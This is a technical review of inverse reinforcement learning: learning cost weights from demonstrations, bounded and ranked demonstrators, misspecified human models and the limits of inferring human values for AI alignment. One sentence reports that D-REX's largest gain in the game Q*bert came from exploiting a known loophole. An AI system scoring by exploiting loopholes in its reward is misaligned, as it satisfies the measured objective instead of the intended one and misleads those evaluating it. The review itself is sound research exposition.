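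To remove noise, Aswani and colleagues first average the choices that people made under similar conditions, then find the parameters with the smallest gap for those averages. For linear, quadratic and some other convex problems, this avoids repeated planning, because a formula called the Lagrangian dual gives lower bounds on the attainable cost, and the best bound equals the lowest attainable cost. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values under certain conditions, including a strictly convex cost and errors that average to zero. The method would be harder to apply to highway driving, because the same traffic situation rarely occurs twice.

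### Faster searches and human movement

Studies of human movement have widely used the residual method because it is fast. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that few of these studies used the learned weights to plan a new movement and compare it with the recorded one. This simple check would have given an upper bound on the smallest distance. They also cite earlier work in which noise of only 0.1° in the joint angles made the method return very different weights.

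Their own method minimises the distance but searches for the weights and the trajectory together, with the optimality conditions as constraints. On a simulated two-jointed arm, it took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for a bilevel search. With noise of 0.1° to 10° in the joint angles, the median error of the recovered movement was 2.37°. In some cases, the recovered movement was nearly right but the weights were wrong, which they attribute to the overlap between features such as joint velocity and jerk. A small distance therefore shows that the features can reproduce a movement, but not which weights produced it.

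*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster search on five recordings of one person pointing at a bar, each from a different starting posture. It used seven costs, including joint velocity, torque and power. The method calculates how the optimal movement shifts when the cost weights change slightly, so it can move along the set of optimal movements towards the recorded one. It took 27 seconds on average, compared with 100 seconds for an ordinary bilevel search. The average errors were similar, at 4.2° and 4.4°, though these averages apparently leave out the fifth posture.

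For that posture, the error was 8.7° with the new method and 19.9° with the bilevel search. Dahmani and colleagues suggest that the chosen costs, rather than the search, were probably responsible. But both methods used the same costs, so the search must account for much of the bilevel error. The 8.7° figure is only an upper bound, because other weights might fit better. The certified lower bound could help settle the question, but it requires linear constraints, and the dynamics of a two-jointed arm are not linear.

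### Detecting missing features from a person's input

A robot can check its features while learning from people. Bobu and colleagues do this using the consistency β. For a quadratic cost, the most likely β is inversely proportional to the gap between the demonstration and the optimum for the given weights. If β is low for all weights, the gap is large for all of them.

They asked 12 people to guide their cup-carrying robot arm, which again had features only for efficiency and for closeness to the table and the laptop. To estimate how likely each demonstration was, the robot compared it with 1,500 trajectories planned for random weights. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights.

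The check failed when the missing feature overlapped with a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The check also raised false alarms. The optimal way to stay close to the table was to lower the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could give the robot low confidence even though it had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations resolved this.

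Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If u is the actual push, u* the smallest one, k the number of free numbers in a push and λ the weight on the person's effort, the estimate is

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)].

Suppose the only feature is height above the table. A straight downward push changes the height efficiently, so β is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways to straighten the cup and happens to lower the arm a little, most of the effort seems wasted and β is low. In recordings of 12 other people, β was significantly higher for corrections that the robot's features could explain. Because the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct, they could use the recordings to learn which values of β indicate a missing feature.

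In the final experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. One version of the robot learned from every push, and the other learned less from pushes with a low β. The second version ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two versions did about equally well when the robot had it.

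Participants also reported that the cautious version made fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the task. But they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, since ignoring a correction does not give the robot the feature it lacks.

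## Learning from demonstrations of known or ranked quality

An analyst may know something about how good the demonstrations are. For example, a driving instructor might judge that a learner's route is at most a few minutes slower than the best one, or that Tuesday's drive was better than Monday's. With such information, IRL doesn't have to assume that anyone drove optimally or that every deviation from optimal driving is random.

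### Bounds on suboptimality

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality. Instead of picking the reward that fits best, they keep every reward that is consistent with all the bounds. In terms of costs, if demonstrator k has average features f̄_k and bound ε_k, the weights θ remain possible if

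θ·f̄_k − min over r of θ·f(r) ≤ ε_k for every k.

The left-hand side is the suboptimality gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already used imperfect demonstrators to reduce the ambiguity that remains after observing an optimal one. Kim and colleagues do not use an optimal demonstrator. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

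If time and risk have weights w and 1 − w, route C has a cost of 3.5, route A has a cost of 5 − 4w, and route B has a cost of 1 + 4w. For the driver who always chooses C, the gap between that route's cost and the lower of the other two is therefore 0.5 + 4|w − 0.5|.

| Bound on the driver's suboptimality | Values of w that remain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
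| 2.5 or more | 0 to 1 |

A planner using any of these weights still takes A or B, but the bound gives a range of trade-offs the driver might have been aiming for.

A second demonstrator can narrow the range. Suppose another driver with the same preferences takes A and is at most 0.4 from optimal. When w is below 0.5, A costs 4 − 8w more than B, so w must be at least 0.45. With the first driver's bound of 1, this leaves w between 0.45 and 0.625. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when the new bound is smaller than that demonstrator's largest gap from optimal under any remaining reward. Here the largest gap is 1, at w = 0.375, which is above the new bound of 0.4.

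### Choosing the bounds

Calculating a driver's suboptimality requires the true cost, which IRL is used to find. Sometimes a substitute is available, such as a racing driver's lap time compared with the track record. Otherwise, someone has to set the bound by judgement.

If nobody can supply a bound, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous one and gradually lowering it, while testing predictions on separate data and checking that the reward still satisfies the constraints. In the four-route example, the lowest possible bound is ε = 0.5, reached at w = 0.5, which is the same weight that minimising the gap directly gives.

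A bound that is too small can exclude the true weight without the analyst noticing. Suppose the driver's real w is 0.6, which makes C's gap 0.9. A bound of 0.4 leaves no weights, so the analyst knows something is wrong. A bound of 0.7, however, leaves weights from 0.45 to 0.55, a range that looks like a precise estimate but excludes 0.6. Adding demonstrators can't bring the true weight back, because each one can only remove weights.

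The warning never appears in the setting Kim and colleagues study, where each action in each state has its own reward. This is because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it satisfies any bound, however small. To avoid such a reward, they choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

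### Recovering the right rewards

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the remaining rewards are to correct. They measure the error as the largest suboptimality that any remaining reward assigns to the truly optimal behaviour. Both theorems assume that no bound is too small.

One theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The error is then at most the mixture's average bound plus the difference in how often the mixture and an optimal policy take each action in each state.

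The other theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Consider a wrong reward under which the truly optimal behaviour is more than δ suboptimal. Suppose some demonstrator's bound ε is within δ of their actual suboptimality under a correct reward, and the optimal behaviour's lead over this demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The lead under the wrong reward is then at least ε − δ. The demonstrator's suboptimality under the wrong reward is this lead plus the optimal behaviour's own suboptimality, so it exceeds ε and the bound excludes the wrong reward. If every such reward has such a demonstrator, the error is at most δ. Meeting this condition requires varied demonstrators and accurate bounds, since a very generous bound is safe but may exclude nothing.

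They also construct cases in which other methods keep a large error. In the case for the maximum entropy model, one demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions and has a small bound, while many others always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. This second group has no effect on the intersection of the constraints, but every demonstrator contributes to the likelihood, so a large enough group makes the worse action look better. The proof fixes each demonstrator's consistency in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate consistency from the data, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

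The case against ranking is weaker because its example uses an incomplete ranking. The best of four demonstrators always takes the first of three actions, the middle two nearly always take the second, and the last always takes the third. The ranking includes only the comparisons in which each of the top three demonstrators beats the last. The estimator gives all the reward to the second action because it appears in more of the winning demonstrations. Adding the comparisons in which the best demonstrator beats the middle two would give the first action the highest reward.

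### Tests with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller from one square to another. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far from optimal the truly optimal policy appeared under the learned reward, so lower numbers are better.

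| Demonstrators | Method | After 1 demonstrator | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is the more impressive result, because no demonstrator was close to optimal.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A solution is a sequence of calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the bounds method, it did so 64% of the time after one demonstrator and 75% after five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

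These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bounds. The new method also used a baseline policy, which in the language-model test wrote "unknown" at every step. This was a strong hint that "unknown" was a mistake, which the maximum entropy method didn't have. The bound was also 0.1 for every demonstrator, even when their knowledge ranged from one portal to 20, so the experiments didn't test whether accurate individual bounds help.

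### Learning from ranked demonstrations

It is often easier to say which of two drives was better than to say how far either was from optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns from such rankings. For a linear cost, it models the probability that trajectory r_j ranks above r_i as

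exp(−θ·f(r_j)) / [exp(−θ·f(r_i)) + exp(−θ·f(r_j))],

and looks for the cost that makes the given ranking most probable. T-REX normally uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum. It trains the network on pairs of short excerpts, which gives it thousands of comparisons from about a dozen demonstrations, and then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. An all-zero reward would give every comparison a probability of one half, so it is no longer a perfect explanation.

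A ranking can show whether an odd choice was a mistake. Suppose the driver who took C says afterwards that A and B would both have been better. A costs less than C only if w is above 0.375, and B costs less than C only if w is below 0.625. So w must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, the same range that a bound of 1 gives, but the ranking doesn't require an estimate of the bound.

If the driver instead says that C was better than both, no positive weights can produce that ranking. With weights that sum to 1, the best fit is w = 0.5, which gives each of the driver's two judgements a probability of only 38%. This poor fit suggests that the driver made a trade-off that a weighted sum can't represent.

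T-REX fits a reward to the ranking rather than to the demonstrations, so its policy can outperform the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained program, ranked by their true scores. The best of three T-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, the exception, it scored zero, compared with 13,235. In Pong it did slightly better than the demonstrations, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

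The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations by watching videos, they put 63% to 88% of the pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Given correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

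### Generating rankings with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations and then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. It assumes that more randomness makes the result worse, ranks the trajectories accordingly and passes them to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. A simulated running robot's score rose from 188 to 973. The largest gain, in the game Q*bert, came from exploiting a known loophole.

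The amount of noise added to a policy is a good guide to the quality of its trajectories if the demonstrator's errors are random, but not if they are systematic. Suppose a driver hesitates behind every lorry. A policy cloned from this driver also hesitates, and random actions disrupt the hesitation, so it is most common in the trajectories with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest. A learned reward that can represent hesitation will probably favour it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects more generally that performance in complex domains may not fall steadily as noise increases.

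Later methods keep the comparisons but change how they obtain or use them. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long tasks, where excerpts from different stages are hard to compare. *TROFI* (2025) uses the T-REX formula to learn from a fixed dataset. *Robometer* (2026), the largest of these efforts, combines comparisons with estimates of progress through a task. Its dataset has over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Robots that learned with its rewards succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternative in each category. This is strong evidence that comparisons help robots complete tasks, though completing a task is a much simpler goal than reproducing someone's trade-offs.

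A competent person may also be unable to demonstrate the best behaviour, for example because a joystick limits how a robot can move. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that ranking such demonstrations isn't enough. Its method learns which states represent progress towards the goal and lets the robot find better ways to reach them.

### Beating the demonstrations on every feature

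In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) look for weights whose optimal trajectory is better than the demonstrations on every feature, without using bounds or rankings. If a trajectory meets this condition, its cost is no higher than theirs under any non-negative weights, so the guarantee holds even if each demonstrator has different weights.

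Usually no trajectory beats every demonstration on everything, so they minimise how far the planned trajectory r_θ falls short. For a demonstration r*, one version of this loss, the subdominance, is the sum over features of

max(0, α_i[f_i(r_θ) − f_i(r*)] + 1).

Feature i adds nothing to the loss once the plan beats the demonstration on it by at least 1/α_i. The algorithm fits the slopes α_i along with the weights. It plans a trajectory, finds the demonstrations that the plan doesn't beat by the required margin, raises the weights on the features where the plan falls short, and plans again.

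With both slopes at 1, overtaking gently, with features (4, 4), has zero loss against the hesitating driver's (5, 5). The hesitating driver's demonstration then has no further influence, so nobody has to identify it as poor. The share of training demonstrations that no longer have influence is, on average, a lower limit on the share of new demonstrations from the same population that the plan will beat. If 30 of 200 still have influence, the plan should beat at least 85% of new ones on average.

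Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 20 people, who each moved a computer cursor to a target 300 times. The features were squared position, velocity and acceleration in two directions. The movements it planned beat 78% of the test demonstrations on every feature. The lowest-cost movements under maximum entropy weights beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from the training data. Some advantage was to be expected, because the new method optimises the percentage beaten. However, the demonstrations were real human movements, unlike most of those used to test T-REX and D-REX.

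The driver who takes C is harder to help because the planner never chooses C. With both slopes at 1, the loss is 2.5 for A or B but would be only 2 for C. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid this problem by training a policy directly on the subdominance, without a cost function in between. Their policy could choose C, although a low enough slope on risk would give A a lower loss than C.

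They compared several versions of this method with T-REX on five simulated tasks. When balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had. It almost never beat a demonstration on every feature on any task. But with a weighted sum of the same features, T-REX had the highest true score on the hopping robot, at 2,657 compared with 1,470 for the main version of the new method. On a simulated moon landing with human demonstrations, the main version averaged 193, the demonstrators 173 and T-REX −569. The other four versions of the new method scored between −487 and 6, so the main version's success may be fragile.

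### When the features are wrong as well

| Method | Information needed besides the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Bounds | A limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality |
| T-REX | A mostly correct ranking |
| D-REX | None, if random actions reliably make the behaviour worse |
| Subdominance | Features for which less is always better |

A missing feature affects these methods differently. If the courteous driver who leaves room for the car behind is optimal under a cost that includes courtesy, the correct bound is zero. Without a courtesy feature, however, no weights may satisfy that bound. The analyst then has to raise it to allow for defects in the features as well as the driver's errors.

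Subdominance can make the problem worse. A car that cuts in sharply may beat the courteous driver on delay, comfort and its own safety. The method then treats the courteous demonstration as poor and ignores it.

Rankings can help because a person who ranks the courteous lane change higher provides information that the features lack. A weighted sum of the old features can't use this information, but a neural network may be able to if the recordings include the car behind. The learned reward can still contain errors. In the theory behind D-REX, Brown and colleagues guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator only if the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds 2e/(1 − γ) plus a term for imperfect training, where e is the maximum error of the learned reward in any state and γ is the discount factor. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the shortfall must exceed 0.4. Poor demonstrators are more likely to meet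 this condition than good ones, so a car that learns from a good driver could end up driving worse than that driver.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the features, using only labels that marked each demonstration as acceptable or not. Learning the features raised the true score on a simulated walking robot from 1,688 with hand-picked features to 2,592, but lowered it from 268 to −269 on the moon-landing task with computer-generated demonstrations.

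## Effects on learned preferences and on behaviour in new situations

A cost function is useful because it can guide a car on roads where the driver gave no demonstrations. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), this use of IRL assumes that the person has a reward function that would produce the right behaviour in the new environment, and that the analyst knows how the person's behaviour depends on it. If no linear cost makes the demonstrations optimal, either the driver's real cost isn't linear in the features or the driver doesn't always minimise it. Either problem distorts the fitted weights.

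### Weights that compensate for a wrong model

Suppose a driver who would prefer 130 km/h obeys a limit of 120, and an analyst forgets the limit and so gives comfort twice the weight of lateness. On a road without a limit, the driver drives at 130, but a car with the learned weights drives at 120. On a road with a limit of 110, both drive at 110, so a test there would not reveal the mistake.

A missing feature has a similar effect. Suppose a driver's true cost is travel time in minutes, plus 1 for each intersection and 3 for each school on the route, and the analyst has no feature for schools. If every route in the driver's home town has one school for every two intersections, a weight of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 per intersection explains every trip. In a town without schools, a car with this weight would take a detour of up to 2.5 minutes to avoid an intersection, while the driver would take one of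 at most 1 minute.

More generally, if a missing feature equals *a* times a known one on the training routes, the learned weight on the known feature includes an extra *a* times the missing feature's weight. The error in a new town is the change in *a* multiplied by the missing feature's weight, so compensation does little harm as long as the relationship between the features stays the same. This may be why IRL can work in practice even though, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts it, "features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". The same survey quotes an assessment that inferred costs have been very successful at guiding self-driving vehicles in unseen environments.

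A perfect fit is even weaker evidence when the reward is flexible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under the maximum entropy model, some reward explains any behaviour in which the person takes every action with positive probability. If the person doesn't follow the model, that reward is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own. A weighted sum of a few features can fail to fit, so the analyst can see that something is wrong.

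### Matching the averages but not the cost

Feature matching guarantees equal cost only if the true cost is linear in the features. Suppose the driver who always takes route C does so to minimise the larger of time and risk. The maximum entropy model that matches this driver's average time and risk assigns all four routes the probabilities shown below.

| Route | Share of the model's trips | Average of time and risk | Half the difference | Larger of the two |
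|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 30.7% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 26.3% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| D | 12.3% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Model's average | | 3.5 | 1.23 | 4.73 |
| Driver's average | | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The driver's cost is 3.5 on every trip, while the model's averages 4.73, or 35% more, even though their average features match exactly. The cost is the larger of time and risk, which equals the mean of the two plus half the gap between them. The mean is linear in time and risk, so the guarantee covers it, and it averages 3.5 for both the driver and the model. The model's excess cost of 1.23 comes entirely from the gap, which is not linear.

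Other policies that match the features can do worse. A policy that takes A on five trips out of twelve, B on five and D on two also averages 3.5 for both time and risk, but its average cost is 5.17. No matching policy can do better than the driver, because the average of the larger of time and risk on each trip is never below the larger of their two averages.

A car that has learned the wrong cost function can choose the wrong route in a new town. Suppose one route has a time of 4 and a risk of 4, and another has a time of 1 and a risk of 6. The driver takes the first. The car minimises a weighted sum with equal learned weights, so it takes the second, which has a lower total but a higher risk.

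### When a wrong model of the person gives the wrong reward

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the assumed model of human behaviour are harmless. Let f be the assumed relationship between rewards and behaviour, g the real one, and R* the person's reward. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The error is harmless if every such R has the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter standard requires R to rank all policies in the same order as R*.

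A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, yields the right optimal policies even when it is wrong, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. By the stricter standard, both this model and the maximum entropy model for unpredictable environments tolerate only a wrong assumption about how consistent the person is.

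These results don't cover a driver the model cannot describe, because Skalse and Abate require that the assumed model could have produced the data. They show that their results mostly carry over to restricted sets of rewards, such as weighted sums of features, but the model must then be able to produce the data with a reward from the restricted set. Suppose a driver's best route is C, and the driver takes it on 60% of trips and each of the others occasionally. A Boltzmann-rational model with an unrestricted reward would correctly identify C as the best route, but one whose reward is a weighted sum of time and risk can't, because no weights make C the most likely route.

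Requiring exactly the right optimal policies is a high standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. The distance between two rewards is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that when behaviour depends continuously on the reward, as in the maximum entropy model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can shift the inferred reward by almost 1. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, can shift it by about 0.5 or more.

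In the example with four routes, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the learned preference. With weights of (0.001, 0.001), the model takes each route about 25% of the time. It does the same with weights of (−0.001, −0.001), which describe someone with the opposite preferences.

The discount result relies on rewards that cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives 950 points for arriving at a place and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These amounts cancel for someone who values a point on the next step at 0.95 of a point now. If the true figure is 0.94, each visit gains 10 points, and larger bonuses with matching penalties would gain more. An analyst who assumes 0.95 can't rule out such rewards, however many demonstrations there are.

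A weighted sum of a few features usually avoids this problem, because features such as acceleration and delay don't cancel out in this way. Fixing the length of the weight vector also excludes people who are almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the restricted set contains the true reward. That is in doubt when no linear cost explains the demonstrations. Linearity also doesn't help if every state-action pair has its own feature, because every reward is then a weighted sum of the features.

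### Conditions for a bounded error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also report a negative result. For any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost as the model assumes and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, yet the squared error in the learned weights is more than half the largest possible. The construction raises the probability of exactly the actions in the dataset, and they consider this unlikely to happen in practice.

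Their positive result gives a bound on the expected squared error:

expected |θ̂ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ* is the person's true weights, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the person's choices and the assumed model's choices under θ*. The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the weights, to curve downwards at a rate of at least c for both the model and the real person.

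In the maximum entropy model with a linear cost, the curvature equals the covariance of the features, so c is the smallest variance of any combination of features whose weight vector has length 1. For the four routes, the multiplier 2/c is about 1.1 at the fitted weights of 0.153 each, 24 at weights of 1 and 169 at weights of 3. Larger weights correspond to more consistent drivers, so the bound is much weaker for drivers whose trips vary little.

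It also assumes that the person has true weights θ*, but a driver who minimises the larger of time and risk has no such weights. The model is not even approximately correct for this driver, since the divergence is log(1/0.263), or about 1.33, even at the best-fitting weights.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using a moon-landing game and small grid worlds where simulated people either underestimated randomness or were short-sighted. The error in the reward grew steadily with the error in the human model. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The reward estimate improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from these recordings. But each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal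 or the position of the landing pad, so one weight could not compensate for an error in another.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. The weights (0.001, 0.001) and (−0.001, −0.001) have a squared distance of 0.000008, which Hong and colleagues would count as negligible. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, their distance is 1, the maximum. This measure is more relevant if a planner will optimise the learned reward, because a planner follows the reward's ranking of policies however small the weights are.

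### A bias that more demonstrations don't remove

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who pursue slightly wrong weights when the true reward is linear. A program chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates the task. Let ε be the most the expert loses, in any of these environments, by following the wrong weights. The loss from using the learned reward is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is ε, and they write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

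More demonstrations don't correct the wrong weights, because the demonstrations fit those weights perfectly. If a driver wants to weight delay and acceleration equally but always acts as if delay mattered 10% more, further drives only confirm the 10%. It is somewhat reassuring that the learned reward still ends up about as good as the expert. When the only error is in the assumption about how consistent the expert is, the bound on the bias grows with the square of that error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

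The theorem covers only small errors. With the settings of the paper's experiments, its condition would allow the expert's weights to differ from the true ones by about 0.000005, while the weight vector can have a length of up to 1. The theorem also requires the expert to follow the maximum entropy model for some linear reward. The driver who always takes C doesn't, so the theorem gives no bound on the harm from that driver's mismatch, which also persists with unlimited data.

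Parts of the reward that had no effect on behaviour in any training environment can add another bias when the reward is used in environments outside the training set. More demonstrations in the training environments don't reduce this bias either.

### The argument about AI alignment

A car with slightly wrong weights may only be irritating, but the stakes would be higher if people used IRL to teach human values to very powerful AI systems, an idea most associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want, Steinhardt and Evans call IRL promising for this purpose but warn about misspecified models. Researchers can check predictions of behaviour against data but can never observe the values themselves, so a method judged only on its predictions can get the values wrong.

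An analyst can infer the wrong preferences by misjudging which actions the person could take, what the person knew, or what the person was planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

In their planning example, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could in principle predict every day correctly, but a small error elsewhere could make it score worse than the enjoyment model. If the only feature in a linear cost is the number of days worked, only a negative weight explains the work, so enjoyment is the only available explanation. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person stops working.

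In language modelling, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it. Steinhardt and Evans cite this as a reason to doubt that a model with the right goal would also predict details of the work better, though they find that expectation reasonable.

In another simulation, a woman named Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days, an analysis that assumed noisy optimality assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it, the estimate only returned to about where it had started, because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise. An analysis that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

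Predicting behaviour better would not always reveal a person's true preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that this person values smoking may be false even though it correctly predicts their behaviour in many situations, including hypothetical ones.

### Mistakes and preferences in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a more general argument. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with it, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward into the observed behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

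Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do a planner that does the opposite of p and a reward of −R, and the description is hardly any longer. With a linear cost, a driver who wants θ·f(r) to be as small as possible, and plans accordingly, takes the same routes as one who wants it to be as large as possible but always plans as if the goal were the opposite.

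Other simple explanations are just as useless, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person did. A linear cost rules this one out unless a feature happens to mark the demonstrated behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it must specify how strong each bias is. This argument is weaker because they present it as a conjecture, and a person's real preferences and biases could be the shortest description of their behaviour. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short.

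The driver who always takes C may be minimising the larger of time and risk without any mistakes, or may want to minimise the average of the two and choose badly. Observing more trips on these four routes would not reveal which, but a car driving on this person's behalf should take C in the first case and the route with the lowest average in the second.

| What the driver wants to minimise | Cost if the car takes A | Cost if the car takes C |
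|---|---|---|
| The larger of time and risk | 5 | 3.5 |
| The average of time and risk | 3 | 3.5 |

### Assumptions and questions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann think a few assumptions about what people want and how they plan might be enough to infer the rest from data, though the assumptions can't themselves come from observing behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The follow-up post *Preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that the purpose of attributing preferences in this sense is to find out what to satisfy, rather than to predict behaviour better.

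For driving, the assumption that nobody wants more delay or more risk is modest. It rules out negative weights, and therefore the reversed explanation. Limiting how suboptimal the driver can be, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, further narrows the range of possible weights. Neither assumption shows whether the driver who takes C is making a mistake.

The assumptions about bias may not need to be exact. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a biased person as noisily rational made the inferred reward much worse, including in a driving task with a short-sighted driver. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias greatly improved the inferred reward, even when the assumed strength was wrong. This would help with a driver who has a linear cost and a familiar bias, but not when the assumed form of the cost is wrong.

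Another option is to guide people's attention as they demonstrate. People may not attend to every feature when they demonstrate a task, so the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies features that the first demonstrations left unclear, directs the person's attention to them and asks for new demonstrations. It then fits one set of weights to all the data, assuming that the person was less careful about the neglected features the first time. The method suits a linear cost with the right features, but if a feature is missing from the robot's list, the robot can't direct anyone's attention to it.

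The analyst could settle the case of route C by asking the driver whether A or B would have been better. The analyst would still have to assume that the answer reflects what the driver wants, which is also an assumption about human behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on choices that people make after careful reflection, but consider it hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

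### Copying the behaviour instead

If the aim is only to reproduce someone's behaviour, the inferred reward doesn't have to be the person's real one, as Skalse and Abate point out in both papers. Copying is also the cautious choice for the four routes, because copying the driver by taking C makes the owner's cost only 0.5 higher than necessary if the driver was making a mistake, while taking A makes it 1.5 higher than necessary if the driver was not.

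Villin and colleagues ran experiments that show when copying can compete with IRL in new environments. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, trained each method on 100 demonstrations and tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" training sets, rewards learned in one environment transferred poorly to every other. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

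| Method | Training environments | Loss, uniform | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
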